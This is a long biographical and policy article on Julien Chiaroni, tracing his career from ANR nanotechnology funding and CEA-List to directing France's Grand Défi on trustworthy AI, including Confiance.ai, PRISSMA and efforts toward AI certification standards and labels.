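# Julien Chiaroni: from CEA research management to France's Grand Défi on trustworthy AI

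## Training and posts before 2019

Julien Chiaroni is a French engineer and research manager. In April 2019 the French government named him director of the Grand Défi on the security, certification and reliability of systems that use artificial intelligence, one of a set of state programmes that each address a single technical problem. Press interest in him follows from that appointment. *Julien Chiaroni*, an index page on the French AI news site ActuIA, lists seven articles from May 2021 to October 2022 on topics such as certification, standards and the ethics of autonomous vehicles. His earlier career is less well known. He trained in physics and materials, then worked for a research funding agency, a consulate and a technology institute before joining the Grand Défi.

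Several French institutions recur in Chiaroni's career. The CEA (Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives) is France's public research body for atomic and alternative energies, and it also does digital, defence and industrial research. According to ActuIA, it had 20,181 employees and an annual budget of €5 billion at the end of 2019. The CEA says the mission of its technological research division, also called CEA Tech, is to design breakthrough technologies for French industry. CEA-List, at Paris-Saclay, is that division's institute for digital systems and AI. The ANR (Agence nationale de la recherche) funds research projects by competition.

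Money for programmes such as the Grand Défi comes through a different channel, the SGPI (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement), which is the office under the prime minister that runs the state's investment programmes for research and innovation. These are the older PIA (Programme d'investissements d'avenir), which went through several rounds, and the newer France 2030. The French government's press release *Les 90 personnalités qualifiées de France 2030 se reunissent au Change Now* (2022) gives the head of the SGPI the title of secretary general for investment in charge of France 2030. Public laboratories compete for this money or build it into their plans. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on the leadership of the CEA, for instance, one speaker discussed the CEA's intention to use PIA and France 2030 funds for hydrogen research.

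### Education

Most of what is public about Chiaroni's training and early posts comes from one paragraph in a press file. The Conseil de l'innovation (2019), the council of ministers and outside experts that chose the Grands Défis, published the file on 17 April 2019, when it announced his appointment. According to this official biography, he holds an engineering degree from ENSPG, the Grenoble physics school now called Phelma, and a research master's in materials from Grenoble-INP, the group of engineering schools that includes Phelma. He also has a specialised master's in digital humanities from Sciences Po, the political science university in Paris.

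Four months earlier, in a press file of 13 December 2018, the Conseil de l'innovation (2018) reported that it had selected a director with a double degree in engineering and political science, and that it would name him once his employer had released him. "Political science" was probably shorthand for the Sciences Po diploma. The 2019 wording is more exact and therefore preferable.

Neither text lists a doctorate for Chiaroni. In the same 2019 file, the council listed one for Olivier Clatz, the director of the Grand Défi on medical diagnosis, who had also worked as a researcher at Inria and Harvard Medical School and then run a start-up. Chiaroni's biography describes someone who organised research, as his first dated job shows.

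### Nanotechnology funding at the ANR, 2008 to 2010

From 2008 to 2010, Chiaroni was a programme manager (*responsable de programme*) at the ANR, where he coordinated the programme on nanoscience and nanotechnology. The programme's budget was about €35 to 40 million a year, according to the official biography.

France had set up the agency only in 2005, to move part of its research funding from standing budgets to competitive grants. According to the ANR's *Annual Report 2009*, the agency received 6,036 proposals that year, funded 1,334 of them and devoted €650.2 million to its calls. Its programme heads were typically active senior scientists who came for a fixed term, often part time, and then returned to their laboratory or moved to another.

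The agency first planned its programmes, with advice from scientists, companies and ministries, and wrote the calls for proposals. At least two outside experts then reviewed each proposal in writing, and a panel of researchers from public bodies and industry classed the eligible ones as recommended, acceptable or not recommended. The panel passed a short list to a steering committee, which proposed the final list to the agency. After the awards, the agency followed the projects through reports and review seminars, and used the results to plan the next calls. A coordinator managed this process for one field, but panels and committees judged the science, so no single manager decided how to allocate the €35 to 40 million.

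In 2009 the nanotechnology programme, known as P3N, received 208 proposals and funded 45 of them with €34.1 million, an average of €757,000 per project. No other thematic programme at the agency received as many proposals or awarded as much money that year; the next largest, on genomics and plant biotechnology, awarded €22.5 million. The biography's figure is consistent with this total and with a press release from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, which listed €35 million of nanotechnology calls in the agency's 2009 budget. The figure fits the regular programme alone, without the money the ministry was adding from the economic recovery plan under the name Nano-INNOV, for which the agency awarded €17 million through a separate call.

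What the programme paid for is clear from the plan that the ANR published for 2010. P3N covered:

- new materials and manufacturing methods
- devices and systems at the nanometre scale
- instruments, modelling and simulation
- uses in medicine and environmental science
- the effects of nanotechnology on society, and what society expected of it

P3N continued an earlier programme, PNANO, in modified form. By 2009 its planners had the first results from PNANO's 2005 round of projects. They counted 42 patents and judged the science excellent, but most of the notable results were in basic research. Only a few were industrial, including the use of giant magnetoresistance (a large change in electrical resistance under a magnetic field) in car sensors. The planners responded by tying basic research more closely to industrial research through partnerships between public laboratories and companies.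 For 2010 they moved the purely fundamental strand into the agency's open programme, where researchers choose their own subjects, and turned P3N towards nanoelectronics and complete miniature systems. The defence procurement agency (Direction générale de l'armement) shared the cost of P3N in 2009.

One argument in the plan bears on Chiaroni's later work. The planners thought France was weak in chip manufacturing, because the factories of the future would be concentrated elsewhere, but strong in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines, such as the controller in a car or an aircraft. They wanted France to master the integration of sensors and processors, and named transport and defence as strategic uses. The programme sat in the agency's department for information and communication sciences, under B. Braunschweig, next to a separate programme on embedded systems. The biography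 credits Chiaroni with coordinating P3N but does not describe his part in its design, so it would be a stretch to read the 2010 plan as his own strategy.

### Scientific attaché in Hong Kong, 2010 to 2012

Chiaroni then spent two years as attaché for scientific and university cooperation at the French consulate in Hong Kong and Macao. Attachés in this role connect French universities, laboratories and funding agencies with their local counterparts and help them reach agreements.

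According to his official biography, Chiaroni contributed to closer relations in research and higher education. Its one concrete example is the signature of a project-funding partnership between the ANR, his former employer, and the Research Grants Council (RGC), which funds university research in Hong Kong. The biography does not describe him as the negotiator, but the dates are consistent with his involvement. The scheme has run since 2012, the last year of his posting, according to the Consulate General of France in Hong Kong's *Agence Nationale de la Recherche (ANR)/Research Grant Council (RGC) Joint Research Scheme*.

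In 2009 the ANR had already run joint calls with foreign agencies, including those of mainland China (12 projects funded out of 65 proposals) and Taiwan (7 out of 35). In a later call for French and Hong Kong teams, the ANR explains that the purpose is to fund projects that need both sides and that stand out from what either country already funds at home.

The scheme stayed small, supporting three projects in the 2019/20 round, including a study of the electronic states of topological materials by Université Grenoble Alpes and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It was still open to applications ten years after it started. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Call for Applications* for the 2022/23 round set a limit of HK$3 million per project for Hong Kong applicants and gave an average of about €280,000 for French ones. The average P3N grant in 2009 was more than two and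 a half times that French average.

A source outside the French administration also confirms both the post and the period. The HKU-Pasteur Research Centre's *Consul General of France in Hong Kong Visits HKU-PRC* (2011) records that Chiaroni made a courtesy visit to the centre on 12 July 2011 with the consul general, Arnaud Barthélemy. The chairman, Leo Kung, received them, and the chief executive, Roberto Bruzzone, and the scientific director, Malik Peiris, presented the centre's research and teaching. The consul general reaffirmed the consulate's support.

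### Director of strategy and programmes at CEA-List

The next known date after Hong Kong is 13 December 2018, when the council's unnamed profile described him as "currently" strategy director of a large research institute. The profile matches the later signed biography almost phrase for phrase, so there is little doubt that it describes him. Both texts also mention earlier operational posts of growing responsibility, scientific as well as managerial, and many joint research projects, often meant for transfer to industry. The 2019 version places these in digital technology, and the 2018 version adds nanoelectronics. Neither gives a year or an employer for them, so they could belong before 2008, after 2012 or in both periods. Public sources do not establish when he took his degrees, where he worked before 2008, what he did between Hong Kong and the List post, when that post began, or whether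 he ever held a separate one at CEA Tech.

Chiaroni is well attested as CEA-List's director of strategy and programmes (*directeur de la stratégie et des programmes*). The council credits him with taking part in the institute's AI strategy and putting it into practice, and with building partnerships between research and industry, above all on trust in AI and on its use in embedded systems.

CEA List, which Chiaroni helped to steer until he left in 2019, relied heavily on partnerships. Its *2019 Activity Report* lists 900 employees, about 500 projects a year and an annual operating budget of €86 million. The institute had to win 75% of that budget, roughly €65 million, from companies, French funders and European programmes. It had more than 200 industrial research partners, 46% of them start-ups and small or medium-sized firms, and ran 40 joint programmes and laboratories with partners. It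 worked in four areas: AI, advanced manufacturing, cyberphysical systems (machines under the control of networked software) and digital health.

In the same report, the institute's director, Alexandre Bounouh, traced its interest in trustworthy AI to the critical systems it had first developed for the nuclear industry, where a failure can cause injury or serious damage. He argued that the public would not accept AI without some form of certification, and that lack of trust was holding back its wider use.

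CEA List and the defence and electronics company Thales, for example, wanted to certify an AI program before building it into a device. They chose a constraint solver, which searches for a solution that meets a set of conditions and is useful for planning. It is a symbolic system, meaning that it works by explicit rules and logic instead of learning from data. Thales wrote the specifications. The List researchers then used Why3, a proof platform from the French computer science institute Inria, to verify the solver and the properties it was supposed to guarantee. From the verified version they extracted code in a language such as C that can run on embedded hardware, and checked that code with Frama-C, List's own analysis tool. CEA List called the result a world first. It is strong evidence that symbolic AI can be verified this way, but a neural network has no such readable logic to check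 against a specification, and by then most companies wanted to use AI that learns from data.

Other projects dealt with AI and software inside machines. In January 2019 the institute and the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance presented a platform that automatically checks a vehicle's electronic configuration after engineers add new functions. The institute's researchers also built a prototype low-power chip that can detect and count people in a room without sending images elsewhere for processing. Both projects fit the themes in Chiaroni's biography, but the credit for them belongs to the teams that did the work.

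François Terrier was also in charge of the subject. According to *François Terrier*, an undated speaker's biography from the RTO Innovation Summit, he was responsible for the AI programme at CEA Tech and for List's strategy on trusted AI, after heading its department for software and system engineering. It is not clear how he and Chiaroni divided the work, or whether they held these posts at the same time. The council's phrase, that Chiaroni "took part in" the strategy, describes his share accurately.

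By 2019, List was already researching trusted AI and cybersecurity, two pillars of the SGPI's strategy, as Bounouh noted with satisfaction. Chiaroni left for a government programme on trusted AI, a field in which his former institute was an obvious candidate to do some of the work.

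## Directing the Grand Défi on trustworthy AI

At its first meeting, on 18 July 2018, France's Conseil de l'innovation chose two Grands Défis, both on AI. One was about medical diagnosis, and Chiaroni would later direct the other. On 13 December 2018 the council described its chosen director without naming him, and it announced his name on 17 April 2019, nine months after choosing the challenge.

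### The original brief

A Grand Défi had to tackle little-explored technical barriers, matter to society, offer some prospect of sales, and draw on strong French laboratories and companies. In its December press file, the Conseil de l'innovation (2018) explained why AI assurance qualified. Cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices depend on software that works safely. Engineers had learned to build trust in classical, deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, but AI was spreading into the same products without comparable guarantees. The council had in mind machines that make decisions in real time, fields such as justice and diagnosis that cannot tolerate a wrong decision, and people who expect fair treatment and need to know that a system is not biased.

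Its contrast between deterministic software and AI is slightly imprecise, because a neural network can also be deterministic once trained. The harder problem is that neural networks lack readable rules, a problem that CEA-List's verified solver had avoided.

The stated aim was to make autonomous AI systems transparent and auditable. One line of work would develop ways to observe, understand and audit how these systems operate, and another would find ways to show that their operation can be explained. The brief was narrower than the programme Chiaroni later presented. Its title included the word "certify", but it did not specify who would certify what, or against which standard.

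### The fund and its arithmetic

The money came from the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie, which the government created on 15 January 2018 with €10 billion in assets. About €1.6 billion was cash from selling shares in Engie and Renault, and about €8.4 billion was shares in EDF and Thales. The state could spend only the income. The Assemblée nationale's *Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie*, a written answer from the finance ministry to the deputy Jean-Luc Lagleize in June 2020, explains the mechanism. A ministerial order of August 2018 set the return at 2.5%, or €250 million a year, until 2022, with a revision in 2023 to follow the rate on 50-year government bonds. That amount was secure only once cash had replaced the shares. Until then, the fund's income came from dividends and interest on its cash.

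The council changed its plan for the €250 million between Chiaroni's selection and his public appointment:

| Planned annual use | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grands Défis | about €150 million | about €120 million |
| Grants to science-based start-ups | €70 million | €70 million |
| Nano 2022, a nanoelectronics plan | €25 million | €25 million |
| Battery plan | none | about €35 million |
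| Not yet allocated | about €5 million | none |

The Grands Défis lost €30 million a year, a fifth of their share, but still had nearly half of the fund's income. The battery plan received €35 million, equal to that cut plus the €5 million that had been unallocated.

Later accounts name other funders. ActuIA reports that the PIA financed the Grand Défi, and publicity for its technical research programme, Confiance.ai, credits France 2030. The home page of PRISSMA, the Grand Défi's project on driverless transport, is titled *Research and Investment Platform for the Safety and Security of Autonomous Mobility* and names the innovation and industry fund.

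These labels overlap. According to the French government's timeline, the state opened four rounds of the PIA between 2010 and 2021, the last worth €20 billion. In October 2021 the president launched France 2030 with another €34 billion, and the combined plan of €54 billion absorbed the fourth PIA. The French government's France 2030 accounts for September 2025 also include income from the innovation and industry fund. These overlaps explain how Confiance.ai can be credited to France 2030, even though it began nine months before the plan. The fund is most likely the original source, because the council tied the Grands Défis to it from the start, but the labels are not enough to identify which budget covered each expense.

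The French government's 2026 budget papers list an action called "Grands défis" under the third PIA, but it is unrelated to Chiaroni's programme. Most of its money, €500 million, goes to investment funds that buy into technology companies around the time of their stock-market listing.

### Three pillars

Chiaroni described the programme's structure in slides for SCI-335, a NATO research activity titled "Autonomy from a System Perspective Version 2.0". The slides probably date from 2021, because NATO's Science and Technology Organisation includes SCI-335 in its highlights for that year.

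He divided the work into three pillars. The first was engineering methods for companies to design reliable AI systems and put them into production. The second was conformity assessment, the tests and documents that show whether a product meets stated requirements. This was done separately for each application because a shuttle bus and a medical scanner fail in different ways. The third was standards, which AFNOR, the French standards association, worked on. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* describes the same division, with Confiance.ai as the first pillar and PRISSMA as the second.

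The pillars depend on one another. A manufacturer may follow an excellent method and still have no way to convince a regulator, and a regulator's tests have little influence abroad unless other countries accept the terms and thresholds those tests use.

It is hard to say how much of this design was Chiaroni's own. The 2018 brief contains no pillars, so the structure took shape after the Conseil de l'innovation had selected him. For the two challenges it added in April 2019, the council expected the programme director to issue calls on particular lines of work. If his job was similar, he turned a broad question into calls that others could answer. PRISSMA's history fits that reading, because the Grand Défi issued the second pillar with the ministry for ecological transition and the driverless transport sector proposed the project in response.

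Others led the research. The technology institute IRT SystemX ran Confiance.ai. By March 2024, Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired Confiance.ai's steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired its executive committee. Chiaroni deserves credit for directing the state's programme and presenting its strategy, while credit for the methods and software belongs to the companies and laboratories. No published decision shows which projects or budgets he settled personally.

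### Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai started in January 2021. Chiaroni's slides list a budget of €45 million over four years, 20 industrial issues, 22 technical barriers and more than 40 use cases. By comparison, the council had allotted €30 million to each of the Grands Défis it added after the first two.

The programme rested on an estimate, also given in the slides, that different industrial sectors shared about 75% of their needs. For example, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer both want to know whether their training data cover the conditions the system will meet, how the system behaves when an image is noisy, and when it is too uncertain to trust. If sectors have that much in common, it makes sense to fund one method for the shared needs and leave the rest to each sector. But the estimate came from the programme it justified, so it is better read as a working assumption than as a measurement.

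The programme had thirteen founding members. Nine were large companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The others were the CEA (Chiaroni's former employer), Inria, and two technology institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX. Calls for expressions of interest later brought in start-ups and more laboratories, raising the total to nearly fifty partners. They worked in Saclay and Toulouse on seven research projects.

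On 6 October 2021, nine months after the launch, ActuIA reported on the first results, six practical use cases. The main release followed on 7 March 2024, when the partners opened their method and a catalogue of software to outside users. According to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*, the catalogue held more than 60 components that the programme had evaluated, including 30 it had developed itself. The rest, then, were existing tools that it had chosen and tested. The components cover the whole life of a system, from data management to monitoring in service, with separate groups for robustness, explainability and measuring uncertainty.

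CEA-List also describes three company trials, and these are the best public evidence of industrial use.

Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles for its inventory, but rain, snow and darkness caused errors. Its team used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the images and turn night scenes into day scenes before they reached the counting model, so the model did not need retraining. Air Liquide reported precision above 98% and fewer errors on night shifts. This is the only one of the three cases with a performance figure, but there is no figure for the old system, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

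Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial images. Its engineers checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and monitored performance using the method's recommended measures of trust. They had taken only the first steps towards industrial use.

Renault already had an AI system that could check the welds on vehicle frames, and knew it was feasible. But its quality managers hesitated to use it at stations where a human operator inspected the welds, especially the critical ones. The Grand Défi was supposed to solve this problem of people responsible for safety not relying on a system that worked. In the first end-to-end evaluation of the method, the partners assessed the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring. CEA-List calls the tools "perfectly applicable" but does not report that the managers changed their minds or that the system went into service at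 those stations.

### PRISSMA

PRISSMA applied the second pillar to driverless road transport. Transport minister Jean-Baptiste Djebbari attended its kick-off on 20 October 2021 at the UTAC site in Linas-Montlhéry. The project's two use cases were shuttles, which already had an approval strategy, and delivery robots, for which the partners had to create one, as PRISSMA's *The project* explains.

French law treats such a service as a whole system. It includes the vehicles, the remote control post and roadside equipment such as connected traffic lights, all on a route or in an area that the operator defines in advance. Before the service opens, those responsible must demonstrate that the whole system is safe, and approved organisations give an opinion on the safety file. STRMTG, a state transport safety body, accredits these organisations and develops the standards for the demonstration. The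 rules lacked a practical way to deal with components that had learned from data.

The project divided the task among eight groups, described in PRISSMA's *Work Packages*. The first, on specification, estimated how critical each AI function was and wrote requirements that a test or an audit could check. For each service, the manufacturer has to state the roads, weather and traffic it designed the vehicle for, and the layout of the sensors. The evaluators then supply the scenarios, measurements and passing thresholds.

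The second group worked on simulation. A simulator can repeat a rare or dangerous event as often as needed, change the light or the weather, and inject faults. It is useful only if it resembles reality, so the group also had to define how to qualify the simulator. The third group dealt with tests on closed sites, where a driving robot can repeat a manoeuvre precisely and instruments around the track provide reference measurements. The fourth prepared tests on real roads, where evaluators can add virtual events to an ordinary drive by combining computer-generated sensor data with data from the vehicle's real sensors.

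The final method changes the order by placing the closed site before the simulator, which works from a digital model of that site. The project's white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), describes this method.

The results then go into the approval file. One possible target is to show that the system is at least as safe as a human driver in an equivalent situation. Arbaretier and colleagues think this cannot be proved exactly, because the variety of situations on the road is endless. They therefore add audits of how the company designed the system, managed its data and organised its quality control. The sixth group worked out what evidence of this kind a manufacturer should provide, and the fifth handled cybersecurity.

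The software changes after approval, and an update that corrects one error may introduce another on a stretch of road where the vehicle used to drive well. Testing and approving a corrected model can take six months to a year for each level of update, and the white paper offers only partial solutions for avoiding a full new validation.

Arbaretier and colleagues acknowledge that some systems performed exceptionally well in simulation but then failed in the real world. Tests on closed sites were often too few to support statistical conclusions, and the partners had not settled when a system has passed enough tests. The method also assumes that training is over and that the algorithm is deterministic, which excludes vehicles that keep learning in service. In September 2024, the partners had yet to apply the method to a complete system. PRISSMA produced a procedure, test tools and proofs of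 concept, but no approved shuttle. In a document from after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition still regarded better safety demonstration and approval as the last step before driverless vehicles could become widespread.

### Standards and AFNOR

The state committed €1.2 million to the third pillar from the PIA and the economic recovery plan, less than 3% of the figure for Confiance.ai. According to ActuIA, AFNOR had a mandate to create the "normative environment of trust" around the tools and processes for certifying critical AI systems. It published a roadmap with six priority areas for AI standards.

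The work is important despite the small sum, because companies need standards to know how to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act in practice. The Act, adopted in 2024, covers risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. PRISSMA's partners found no consensus on how to apply it to driverless transport, and wrote a first set of requirements themselves.

Who writes the standards also matters, since a large manufacturer can send specialists to committee meetings for years and a start-up usually cannot. In December 2021 AFNOR, the start-up association France Digitale and the SGPI, the office that led the Grand Défi, issued a joint press release on bringing small technology firms into the process. The announcement recorded an intention, and ActuIA asked in its headline whether these firms would "soon be involved". The Franco-German label that Confiance.ai pursued from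 2022 was part of the same effort to gain recognition beyond France.

### After September 2024

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024. Its partners had planned a foundation to look after the results, and SystemX and several large companies later founded the European Trustworthy AI Association. The association maintains the method and the open-source tools and, according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, is open to companies, laboratories, regulators and certification bodies. Without such a body, the catalogue would have aged quickly because the programme had designed it before generative AI became common in industry.

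Some partners also began to sell services based on the work. ActuIA mentions compliance tools from Airbus Protect, integration services from Sopra Steria and a specialised master's degree from CentraleSupélec and SystemX, as well as plans for a start-up that would sell software for managing AI components. The partners clearly expected a market, but neither these offers nor the number of partners or published documents shows how many customers bought anything.

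National policy did little to create the demand. In a November 2025 report, the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, found that the AI strategy had only one instrument to help companies adopt AI: IA Booster, a scheme for small and medium-sized firms. The government had cut its budget from €25 million to €10 million. The auditors explained that France 2030 concentrates on supply. Confiance.ai likewise gave manufacturers methods and tools but left them to decide whether to use them.

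On 26 June 2026, SystemX announced CSIA, a 48-month project on trust in AI systems. The project extends the Confiance.ai method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) describes about ten planned use cases, including a chatbot for querying historical flight data, a tool that helps air traffic controllers allocate runways, and a system for planning ships' routes. The partners also want to adapt the method to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which SystemX expects to apply from 2 August 2027.

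CSIA's list of partners is limited evidence of how well Confiance.ai satisfied its members. Four of the nine founding companies of Confiance.ai have joined CSIA: Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. Three of these work in defence or aerospace, where certification was already routine. The other five founders, Renault, Valeo, Airbus, Air Liquide and Atos, were not among the initial partners, although the consortium remains open to them.

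## His public arguments and later record

As director of the Grand Défi, Chiaroni argued in detail, under his own name, that companies would not put AI into safety-critical products until someone could guarantee how it behaves. He also thought European manufacturers could win markets if they learned to prove that their AI met the requirements, but this view appears mostly in texts he co-wrote, and the evidence for it is thinner.

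### Trust as a condition for industrial use

His fullest statement is a March 2021 article in *Enjeux numériques*, a journal in the Annales des Mines series. The English version, *Building trust* (Chiaroni, 2021), starts from the opacity of deep learning, the "black box" problem, which prevents developers from guaranteeing that a system will work properly. He thought this mattered little for most everyday uses. To show where it does matter, he borrowed a comparison from Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, between a machine that spoils an evening by recommending the wrong film and a driverless car that can cause a serious accident by making the wrong decision.

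This distinction limits his claim. As he acknowledged, search engines and voice assistants had spread widely even though their inner workings remained opaque, so proof of reliability is not a condition for using AI in general. His claim is more plausible for critical products. Renault's quality managers hesitated over a weld inspection system that already worked, and in December 2021 ActuIA reported on an EY-Parthenon survey in which manufacturers confirmed that they needed certified or validated AI. Such a survey shows what companies want, but not necessarily what they will pay for.

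Chiaroni wanted engineers to assess the whole system, including the data, the algorithms and the electronics that run them. He counted the data as part of the system because a learned function depends heavily on them. He also wanted the assessment to cover the conditions of use, since they can change during a product's life. A camera system that works well in a factory may fail when the lighting changes, even if the algorithm stays the same.

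He grouped the requirements under responsibility, reliability with explainability, and certification, and admitted that they overlap. Several of his definitions are demanding:

- **Robustness:** the system gives correct answers even in unknown situations or under malicious interference.
- **Controllability:** it does what people expect of it and nothing else, and stays within its intended conditions of use.
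- **Auditability:** people can understand a wrong decision afterwards and correct it.

Certification would apply only to some products, depending on the sector and the risk.

Chiaroni cited with approval several of the many ethical charters for AI that existed by 2021, but he did not think they were enough. In the French original, *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes* (2021), he wrote that the application of such principles must be "démontrée et prouvée" (demonstrated and proved), as in other industries. To do this, engineers would collect evidence throughout the design, for instance that the training data represent the intended use, which would reduce the number of tests needed at the end.

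He repeated this programme at the Teratec forum on 24 June 2021. In the abstract of his talk, *Trustworthy AI for Industry* (Chiaroni, 2021), he called for work on the same three fronts as the Grand Défi's pillars and described it as key to industrial competitiveness. He allowed for assessment either by manufacturers themselves or by a third party. According to the biography beside the abstract, his scientific and management posts before CEA-List were at Leti, the CEA's microelectronics institute, but it gives no dates.

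The talk drew on the *Franco-German position paper on "Speeding up Industrial AI and Trustworthiness"* (2021), which Chiaroni had edited with Sonja Zillner, with a contribution from Caj Södergård. The paper's twelve-page consultation version summarised a series of workshops. Gaia-X, the European data infrastructure initiative, described it as a paper of the Big Data Value Association, so it was not a joint position of the two governments.

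The editors named technical complexity, trustworthiness, the move to industrial production, and data infrastructure as barriers to adoption. They proposed a framework with tools for the whole life of a system, demonstrations in real products, conformity assessment and standards. The abstract of the *Franco-German position paper* adds that the work would need resources beyond the means of any private European organisation, so governments and the EU would have to support it. The promised competitive advantage from trusted AI gives companies a reason to pay for the work themselves, but no single firm will probably fund enough of it, because methods and standards also benefit firms that did not pay. Chiaroni was running a state programme based on that reasoning.

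### The Digital New Deal report

Digital New Deal is a French think tank that campaigns for European digital sovereignty. In 2022 it presented *Trusted AI, a strategic opportunity for digital and industrial sovereignty*, a report with 18 proposals. Chiaroni and Arno Pons of the think tank spoke for the report in an interview that ActuIA published on 6 July 2022. The interview's introduction does not name the report's authors, so it does not establish whether the two men alone wrote it. ActuIA printed their answers jointly, so the views below are attributed to both.

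Chiaroni and Pons wanted official labels for AI that would let manufacturers show that their products complied with the law. In their scheme, charters state values, regulation turns the values into obligations, and harmonised standards translate the obligations into technical terms. Labels, audits, certification and investigations then show whether a product complies. Different bodies would handle each stage, which they called a "separation of powers".

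They objected to private self-labelling because it makes dominant companies even more opaque. When a firm writes the criteria, checks its own product and awards itself the label, outsiders have nothing independent to rely on. Their objection is compatible with the self-assessment Chiaroni had accepted a year earlier, since a manufacturer can check its own product against requirements somebody else wrote. The AI Act later allowed this for many high-risk systems.

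They proposed that a European counterpart to NIST (the US standards institute) or LNE (France's national metrology and testing laboratory) issue the labels. The labels would have an "extraterritorial vocation", meaning they should carry weight outside the EU. LNE is closer to what they had in mind than NIST, which develops measurements and standards but does not label AI products.

Public bodies have since taken on some of the testing. On 31 January 2025, France inaugurated INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the state's digital platform experts at PEReN, and LNE. LNE (2025) reported that it had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's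 research centre were testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. These efforts still fall some way short of a single European body with the power to award a label.

Chiaroni and Pons also called for two new governance bodies. One would govern AI and data together, which fits Chiaroni's earlier view that data are part of the system. The other would be an industrial alliance for AI, modelled on what Gaia-X was doing for data.

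Their most ambitious economic proposal was "InfraTech", a grouping of start-ups that make software infrastructure. These firms would combine their products into a complete package, which other companies could build on without paying to develop their own. The lower entry costs would help small European firms compete in markets where the largest supplier tends to take the whole market. The diagnosis is reasonable, but they did not explain in the interview who would pay for the package or how competing start-ups would agree on its design.

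The two men presented all this as an "AI of the Enlightenment". They contrasted ethical and transparent European AI with American AI that serves Silicon Valley and Chinese AI that serves state surveillance. This contrast is too simple to help much in assessing a product, and little of it applies to a system that counts gas bottles. But their argument did widen the subject, with examples including consumer credit, job recommendations and health, where the harm may be an unfair decision about a person rather than a physical accident.

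They believed that trusted AI could help European industry "(re)conquer markets" from the large technology companies. The Paris-based Institut Montaigne made a similar case in *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), subtitled "a European imperative, a French opportunity". Chiaroni had used nearly the same pairing in 2021. The agreement shows that the idea had support among policy experts, but not that foreign customers will pay more for a European guarantee.

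### The Franco-German label

Some of these ideas became a concrete plan three months after the interview, when Confiance.ai and VDE, a German technology organisation, signed a memorandum of cooperation in Paris on 10 October 2022. They intended to create a joint label for trustworthy and responsible AI in 2023. The German side had ten partners, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV SÜD.

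According to Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022), the label was to rest on a common frame of reference made up of the features that make AI reliable, a method for evaluating them, and performance indicators. The partners would combine their existing work, including VDE's AI Trust Standard & Label, and tie the new label closely to the future harmonised standards. They hoped to extend it to the rest of Europe through a future industrial alliance on AI.

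Chiaroni, quoted as director of the Grands Défis at the SGPI, said the alliance's strength lay in a shared will to promote trustworthy AI. Sebastian Hallensleben, his counterpart at VDE, thought principles were easy to agree on but hard to put into practice. He also predicted, in VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, in Europe and worldwide. Neither man offered market evidence for this prediction.

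The plan also departed from the July proposals, in which Chiaroni and Pons had preferred official labels with separate bodies at each stage. The companies developing the new label included some that would presumably apply for it. Because the SGPI, research institutes and a testing company were also involved, it was more than a private self-label, but the group developing it was still not the independent public body that the two men had described.

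The last public announcements about the label date from October 2022, and there is no sign that any product ever carried it. Part of its basis, the harmonised standards, was certainly missing in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. These European standards give companies that follow them a legal presumption of conformity. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025. They missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Public documents about the label and the Grand Défi do not show how far the standards had progressed by late 2026.

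Franco-German work on industrial AI also continued through a dialogue between industry executives, which the French embassy in Germany started in January 2025. Inria, the engineering school group IMT and the German research organisation Fraunhofer led the dialogue. According to Fraunhofer, the participants later submitted proposals for a sovereign and competitive European AI ecosystem to officials from both governments.

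### Costs, testing and general-purpose models

Companies have to pay for proof, and a small firm has fewer products over which to spread the cost. Industry groups have also complained about the wider burden of regulation. BDI and MEDEF (2025), the main German and French business federations, asked for a "simply regulated" AI ecosystem with coherent and practical legal frameworks. *AI is law*, a report by Bernard (2025) that Pons and Olivier Dion coordinated, discusses the difficulties companies may face in applying the rules and recommends simplifying some of them.

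Chiaroni and Pons's partial answer was InfraTech, which was meant to lower the cost of entering the market. Self-assessment and the open tools from Confiance.ai may also help. But companies would still have to pay specialists to prepare the evidence, and in the interview they gave no estimate of what a label would cost a small company. Without an estimate, it is hard to tell whether certification would open markets to start-ups or protect the large manufacturers that can afford it.

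Chiaroni himself pointed out that evaluation is technically difficult. Evaluators have to check that the training data cover the conditions of use, ask whether some cases appear so often that they bias the result, and then choose what to measure. In the French article he asked how to run enough tests, and his English translator added, "What is 'enough'?"

Chiaroni proposed using simulation more often, with scenarios that represent the intended conditions and how they might change. The simulator also needs validating, and he suggested feeding it real data and comparing its results with physical tests. The plan was sensible, but PRISSMA, which later took on this validation, had partners who in 2024 had still not settled how much testing was enough. His definition of robustness is even harder to satisfy, because nobody can test a system in every situation its designers failed to imagine. Evidence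 from the design process can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it.

Chiaroni's method depends on a defined use, such as inspecting welds or driving a shuttle along a known route. General-purpose models such as chatbots have no comparable boundary, because their users decide what to ask of them. Chiaroni does not address this case in his texts of 2021 and 2022, which all came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

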